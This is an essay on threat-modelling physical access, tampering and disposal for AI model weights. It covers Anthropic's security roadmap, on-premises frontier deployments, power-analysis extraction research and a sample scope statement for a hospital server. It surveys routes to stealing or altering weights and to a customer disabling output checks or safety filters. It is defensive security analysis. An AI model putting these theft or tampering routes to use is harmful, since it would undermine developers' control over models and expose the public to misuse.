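Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all of the company's deployed models. Both remain in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The policy also provides for external reviews of the Risk Reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review.

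In the October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic (2026) still aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but does not list those attackers. Anthropic also warns that it can't guarantee a specific level of protection against future attackers. It removes some details from the public version and gives the full version to its full-time employees, its board and the Trust.

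One of Anthropic's original goals was to start ambitious research projects on security. The candidates listed in *Previous goals* (2026) included studying whether confidential computing could protect models throughout their development and building a small imitation of a highly secure research environment, with isolated networks and comparable physical security. Anthropic chose the imitation environment and a project for verifying model outputs.

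By May, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, which is when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the first phase of the project from May to September so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. In October, it reported that it had built prototype environments and measured how much they slowed people down, but "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work". It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

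Leaving physical controls until later makes sense if the main question is whether researchers can work on an isolated network at all. But the prototype therefore provides little evidence of how well such an environment would resist an attacker in the building. Isolating a network also makes physical attacks relatively more attractive, because it blocks easier ways to attack.

For the other project, which is more relevant to tampering, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs from its live service come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that an attacker had replaced or altered the model, which checking the stored file might miss. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the text its models exchange internally, which caught one harmless fault. A customer who had altered the model on its own server could try to disable the output check.

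### Anthropic's own data centres

In another roadmap goal, "Leveling up across the board", Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. On 19 October 2026, it added goals on "datacenter physical security and platform security", explaining that both matter more as it builds its own data centres and increases its bare-metal deployments. On bare metal, software runs directly on a server without a cloud provider's layer of virtual machines.

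Anthropic, rather than a cloud provider, is responsible for the hardware in its own data centre. It has to decide who may enter and how to retire drives, and find people to carry out those decisions. On bare-metal servers, it may lose the protection a cloud provider's software normally supplies, even if the provider still owns the building.

The new goals are a clear sign that Anthropic considers physical access part of its security work. But the target is to complete a strong majority of the whole list, so Anthropic could meet it without finishing every improvement to physical security. "Datacenter physical security" also may not include what happens to drives after they leave the building. Anthropic could remove that doubt by listing disposal separately.

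On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next frontier model from November to January to improve safety and security. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, to make it harder for hackers to steal the weights.

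A restricted cluster protects only the copies inside it. If Anthropic later offers the same model through three cloud companies, a thief can target the least secure one. Restricting the cluster is most useful before release, when it may hold the only copies, and for models that Anthropic never releases.

### Frontier weights in customers' hands

Some of the best-known leaks of model weights involved people who had permission to hold them, and required no break-in or physical attack on hardware. RAND notes that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked by 2024, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. LLaMA appeared online about a week after Meta began offering copies to approved researchers. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

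Developers now offer stronger models on customers' premises, such as Gemini on customer-owned hardware and Claude in AWS's AI Factories, with more protection than earlier copies had. These arrangements reduce the number of people who can simply copy the weights file, but they also place the weights near people who work for neither the developer nor its cloud partner.

Those people are hard to fit into the categories Anthropic used in 2025. An electrician at a bank that hosts an AI Factory might work beside the racks every day. If physical access to the machines makes someone a sophisticated insider, ASL-3 would not have covered the electrician. If a sophisticated insider must have authorised access to the weights, ASL-3 would have covered the electrician, and Anthropic would have needed to show that the racks could resist them. The bank could reasonably ask which definition applies before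 deciding whom to let into the room.

The bank and AWS would also have to divide the measures that RAND recommends. The bank can guard the door and log visitors. AWS is better placed to inspect the racks for unauthorised devices, since it knows what should be there, and a dishonest bank wouldn't report a device it had installed. Someone also has to record which drives have held weights, so that AWS can account for all of them when it takes the equipment away.

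## Deciding when an assessment should cover physical access and disposal

ETSI, Intel and AMD each leave some physical attacks out of scope, which may be right for their own purposes. Whether an AI developer should do the same depends on what its hardware stores, who has the hardware, and what someone could do with the contents.

### The case for leaving physical attacks out

The main case for leaving physical access out of an assessment is that physical attacks don't scale, an argument familiar from consumer devices. In *IoT cybersecurity risks*, Armand, De Bock and Ferreira (2021) describe the view that hardware attacks are by nature "unitary and not massive" and therefore less serious than flaws in wireless protocols, but they don't accept it.

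A second argument is that a determined owner can eventually get past a device's defenses. The *Chrome Security FAQ*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, puts "physically-local" attacks outside Chrome's threat model. Someone logged in to a computer as its user can replace Chrome's program files, change its settings and read all the user's data, and Chromium says no application can defend against that. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* similarly lists local attacks among the reports that don't earn a reward, and Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* includes unrestricted physical access among the ways a computer stops being its owner's.

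Mass distribution makes physical access a greater risk. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft, assumes that some users will always obtain any widely distributed work, such as music, films or software, in a form they can copy. If the same is true of models, protecting one on a mass-market phone only delays the leak.

Testing can also take a lot of work and show little. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated power analysis against trained networks and gave the attacker noise-free measurements. Recovering an encryption key took fewer than ten recordings. Extracting a working copy of a simple eight-layer network took 5,000, and an 11-layer network took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 recordings weren't enough. The number of recordings needed grew exponentially with the number of layers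 but depended little on the number of weights.

Qaiss and colleagues give two reasons. Each layer of a network discards some of the variety in its input, so the numbers in deep layers differ less from one run to the next, and the attacker has less information for telling candidate weights apart. Floating-point addition also rounds off small terms, so different weights can produce exactly the same stored total. With realistic noise, attacking the first layer alone required more than ten million recordings. A laboratory reproducing the attack on a customer's product would presumably need as many.

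Instead of covering physical access and disposal, a security team with a fixed budget could spend the money on fixing weak passwords and software flaws, which people can exploit from anywhere in the world. ETSI made roughly that choice in EN 303 645.

### The case for including them

Physical access to one device can expose the weights everyone uses, because a developer usually ships the same weights to every user. *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026) treats shared weights as the realistic case for mobile apps.

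Leaks are also irreversible, as RAND says of past leaks of leading models. RAND's cost figures show the incentive to steal a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (short pieces of text). These figures date from 2024 or earlier, but training a model costs so much more than running a stolen one that the exact amounts hardly matter.

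The attacker may also own the hardware. Microsoft warns in its guidance on edge AI that attackers may have physical access to devices and local access to the model's files. Unlike a laptop's owner, whom Chromium is designed to protect, an edge server's owner may be someone the developer wants to keep out.

Arm's *The role of physical security in IoT* adds that attackers turn to hardware as other ways in become harder, and that the tools are getting cheaper. Arm designs chips and benefits when customers worry about physical attacks, but the cheap TEE.fail interposer supports its point about cost. *Physical attacks and their consequences*, a chapter on hardware by Armand and colleagues published by Techniques de l'Ingénieur, answers the scaling argument by pointing out that a local attack can reveal flaws that someone can then exploit remotely, as happened with the Philips Hue lamps.

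### Where the two sides actually disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the arguments are about different products. Chromium's reasoning concerns an application running on an operating system that someone else made. On ChromeOS, where the browser and the operating system are closely integrated, Chromium may treat a local user's bypass of an employer's policy as a security bug. A company that designs a whole device, including its chips, has even more control, so it can't simply rely on the same reasoning as a browser maker.

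Biddle and colleagues limit their argument in a similar way, to objects that go to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. They set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold. Their pessimism therefore fits a model on a million phones much better than a model on 50 customers' servers. They also observe that copy protection typically lasts for months to years, which may be too short for a film studio but might be long enough for a developer that replaces its model every year.

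The claim that owners eventually get past defences bears on whether to build them, but it doesn't settle whether to do the assessment. A developer that learns that any buyer could copy its model in an afternoon can still ship a smaller one or keep the model on its own servers, and it needs the assessment to make that choice sensibly.

### The scaling argument with numbers

Suppose a company sells 100,000 devices that all contain the same model, and each device independently has a 1-in-100,000 chance of having its contents extracted. These numbers are illustrative.

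On average, one device in the fleet leaks its contents. If those contents are its owner's passwords, the harm stays with that device, and the expected harm across the fleet equals the harm from one device. The scaling argument works well in this case.

Weights are different because one successful extraction is enough. If *N* is the number of devices and *p* is the chance for each one, the chance of at least one leak is

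1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a leak of one owner's passwords does $200 of harm and a leak of the model costs the developer $10 million, the expected loss across the entire fleet is $200 from passwords and about $6.3 million from the model.

If the chance per device is one in a million instead, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 9.5%, and the expected losses fall to $20 and about $950,000. Making each device ten times harder to open is therefore worth a good deal. But the benefit disappears if the product sells a million devices, because the chance of a leak then returns to 63% even at the lower rate.

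All of this assumes that the devices are independent, and in practice they aren't. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) compares house burglaries, which happen to different homes at different times, with floods, which reach everyone in the neighbourhood or no one. A flaw in the start-up code that all the devices share is like a flood. In the extreme case, such a flaw is the only way in, and there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that someone finds it. The chance of any leak is then only 0.001%, but a leak would expose all 100,000 devices. The expected number of exposed devices is still one, but that average doesn't show the most important risk, which is that a company that could easily compensate one customer might not survive having to compensate all of them.

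The second problem is that people choose what to attack. Schneier points out that attackers, unlike floods, adapt to the defences in their way. Someone who wants the model will buy a device, pick the version with the weakest protection, and buy another if the first one breaks. For this kind of attacker, counting teams makes more sense than counting devices. If 20 capable teams each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, whether the company has sold a thousand devices or a million. With three such teams, it is about 14%. A popular product may attract more teams, however. Before estimating a rate per device, it helps to ask who would want this model and how much they would spend to get it.

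### Adding disposal

Suppose owners retire 20,000 of the devices in a year and fail to wipe 5% of them. Then 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 devices leave with their contents. These figures are also illustrative, and 5% may be too low. At the 61% that Giese and Noubir reported for used Echo Dots, the number would be 12,200.

If 1,000 consumer devices holding the same model are discarded, there could be up to 1,000 separate losses of owners' data. The added risk to the weights may be almost nothing, because anyone who wanted the model could have bought a new device in a shop. Disposal matters more for the weights when the hardware isn't on general sale. If a developer supplies a model only to a few vetted customers, a discarded server might be an outsider's only opportunity to obtain it.

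Disposal is also one of the cheaper risks to reduce. If a clearer reset button cut the failure rate from 5% to 1%, 800 fewer devices a year would leave with their contents still on them, and the maker wouldn't have to redesign a chip.

### Four deployments

The table applies this reasoning to four cases. The entries are judgements, and an unusual product could justify different ones.

| Deployment | Copying | Tampering | Disposal | Who should test |
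|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published open-weight model | Out of scope, except for private additions | In scope if people rely on the output | In scope for user data and private additions | The organisation that deploys it |
| Small proprietary model in a consumer device | In scope, on the assumption that someone will succeed | In scope where the model protects someone | In scope for user data and weights adapted to the user | The device maker, and an outside laboratory if the model has a security function |
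| Frontier model on a customer's server | In scope | In scope | In scope | A laboratory chosen by the developer, with the customer's cooperation |
| Model controlling machinery | In scope if the weights are secret and valuable | In scope, and the first priority | In scope for credentials, site data and reused controllers | The machine's builder, then the operator on site |

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of an open-weight model once its developer has published it. *Input threats*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, likewise recommends controls against model theft "unless the model is publicly available". OWASP recommends these controls because many attacks through a model's inputs become far easier for someone who can examine the model. Anyone can examine a published model, so the organisation that deploys it should assume that attackers have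 already practised on their own copy.

Tampering still matters when a model's weights are public, because an attacker can alter a bank's fraud filter either way. Checking the file against the developer's published hash is an easy first test. If the bank trained an adapter on its own records, that adapter is private and needs to be protected from copying and disposed of carefully, even though the base model doesn't.

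Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* states that Chrome can't prevent people from seeing model weights on their own devices. Likewise, a company that ships a small proprietary model in a consumer device shouldn't claim to prevent copying, but it should find out what a copy would let someone do to other customers.

*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* tested existing defences against an attacker who had studied the model on one device and then tried to fool the same model elsewhere. Only retraining the model with different settings protected it effectively, and that would be expensive to do for every customer. The paper's own method, VeilNN, gives each user a differently altered version of the model and reduced the success of these attacks by 49% on average. This is useful for a face-recognition lock but does nothing to prevent piracy, because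 every altered version still works.

An engineer can do the first test without a laboratory by trying to find the model file and, if it is encrypted, trying to capture the model from memory. Side-channel testing makes sense mainly where devices share a decryption key.

At disposal, the factory model can usually stay on the device. According to Google, Chrome deletes Gemini Nano when disk space runs short or when a user hasn't met the eligibility conditions for 30 days. Someone who sells a laptop the day after using the model may well pass it on, but the buyer could have downloaded it anyway. A factory reset should erase any weights that the device has adapted to its owner, because Chromium says that weights trained on data from the device may embody information about the person and need the same treatment as other sensitive data.

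Few customer servers hold a frontier model, but each of those models is valuable, and the customer has plenty of time with the server. If 50 customers each had a 1% chance of leaking the model (illustrative again), the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. That is a serious risk for a model that could help someone build a weapon, and the harm wouldn't be limited to the developer.

Neither the customer nor the equipment's supplier should be the only tester, because the customer may be the attacker and the supplier has an interest in a good result. An independent laboratory could check whether an administrator can capture the decrypted weights, how well the hardware protects its keys, and whether the customer can remove a safety filter without the developer noticing. To test disposal, the laboratory could pick retired drives at random before they leave the building and try to read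 them.

The laboratory could reasonably exclude direct extraction of the weights by power analysis. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from an edge device. But they found that making a copy with similar accuracy takes orders of magnitude fewer recordings than making an exact one, and a thief would often be content with the approximate copy. The exclusion is sound for now, but the assessment should record the date it was made.

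When a model controls machinery, the worst outcome is an injury. A corrupted weight stays in use until someone reloads the model, so a robot arm could repeat the same wrong movement all day. *TERMon* (2026) proposes a hardware monitor to detect such problems on edge devices. Its threat model covers changed weights and manipulated inputs but excludes faults in the processor's registers, arithmetic and control flow, so a factory couldn't rely on it alone.

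Microsoft recommends treating a model's output as a suggestion and having a separate component with fixed rules decide which actions to allow. It also recommends that any irreversible or high-consequence action require independent approval, fail-safe behaviour or an interlock, which blocks a machine from operating in unsafe conditions. A tester can check these safeguards by loading a deliberately altered model and seeing whether the machine stays safe. The test is simple and doesn't depend on how the tampering happened.

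The machine's builder should do this, since the model's developer may not know how far the arm can reach or who stands next to it. The operator should repeat the test after installation and after repairs. The operator should also check whether someone with a key to the cabinet can disable the interlock, because workers under pressure may want to switch off a safeguard that slows the line. When the operator retires a controller, the main concerns are that it still holds passwords for the plant's network and that someone might install it, with an outdated model, in another machine.

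### What a scope statement should record

Zephyr Project's *Sensor Device Threat Model*, written for a small connected sensor, says that spelling out a threat model helps developers direct and prioritise their work. A usable threat model statement for physical access and disposal needs seven entries. The example below is for an imagined hospital that runs a licensed frontier model on its own server.

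| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Assets | The developer's weights and keys, patients' records, the hospital's prompts, and the correctness of the model's answers |
| Custody | The hospital owns the server and controls the room, and a contractor repairs the machine |
| Access | Hospital IT staff have administrator rights and sustained physical access, while cleaners and visitors have brief access |
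| Life stage | Delivery, operation, repair, replacement of drives, end of contract and resale |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Power analysis of the weights, because no one has demonstrated it on a complete model of this kind; armed robbery, because the hospital's general security plan covers it |
| Party responsible for each exclusion | The developer for power analysis, the hospital for robbery |
| Review triggers | A new attack on this processor, a change of owner or site, a more capable model, the end of hardware support, and a fixed date each year |

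An assessment should describe custody in more detail than the custodian's name. Hackaday's *Kerry Scharfglass Secures Your IoT Things* (2019) contrasts a smart lock with a medical device whose makers accepted minimal security because professionals use it in a controlled setting. If the lock's owner rents the home to travellers, a stranger has extended access to the lock and could take it off the door without looking very suspicious. Naming the homeowner as the lock's custodian would be accurate but would leave out this risk.

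Each exclusion needs its own reason, because different events could undermine each one. New research could undermine the hospital's reason for excluding power analysis, and a change to its general security plan could undermine its reason for excluding armed robbery.

Microsoft advises organisations to identify who is responsible for each decision to release weights, keys or data. Naming someone responsible for each exclusion extends this idea, but a party can't take responsibility for an attack it might carry out itself. The hospital can be responsible for keeping thieves away from its patients' records, but not solely responsible for keeping its own administrators away from the developer's weights. If nobody else will take on that responsibility, the developer should either record that it accepts the risk or keep the weights off the site.

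Review triggers matter because exclusions do get overturned. Chromium once excluded fingerprinting, the practice of identifying people by their browser's characteristics, from Chrome's threat model, but changed its position in August 2019. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* describes a larger revision after the discovery of Spectre, a new class of side-channel attack on processors. For the hospital's server, a practical way to make an approximate copy of the model through power analysis would be a similar reason for review.

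A review may be necessary even if attackers have learned nothing new, for example if the hospital sells the server to a clinic or the developer puts a more capable model on the same machine. The statement should specify who watches for each trigger, since the hospital will know first about a sale and the developer will probably hear first about a new attack.
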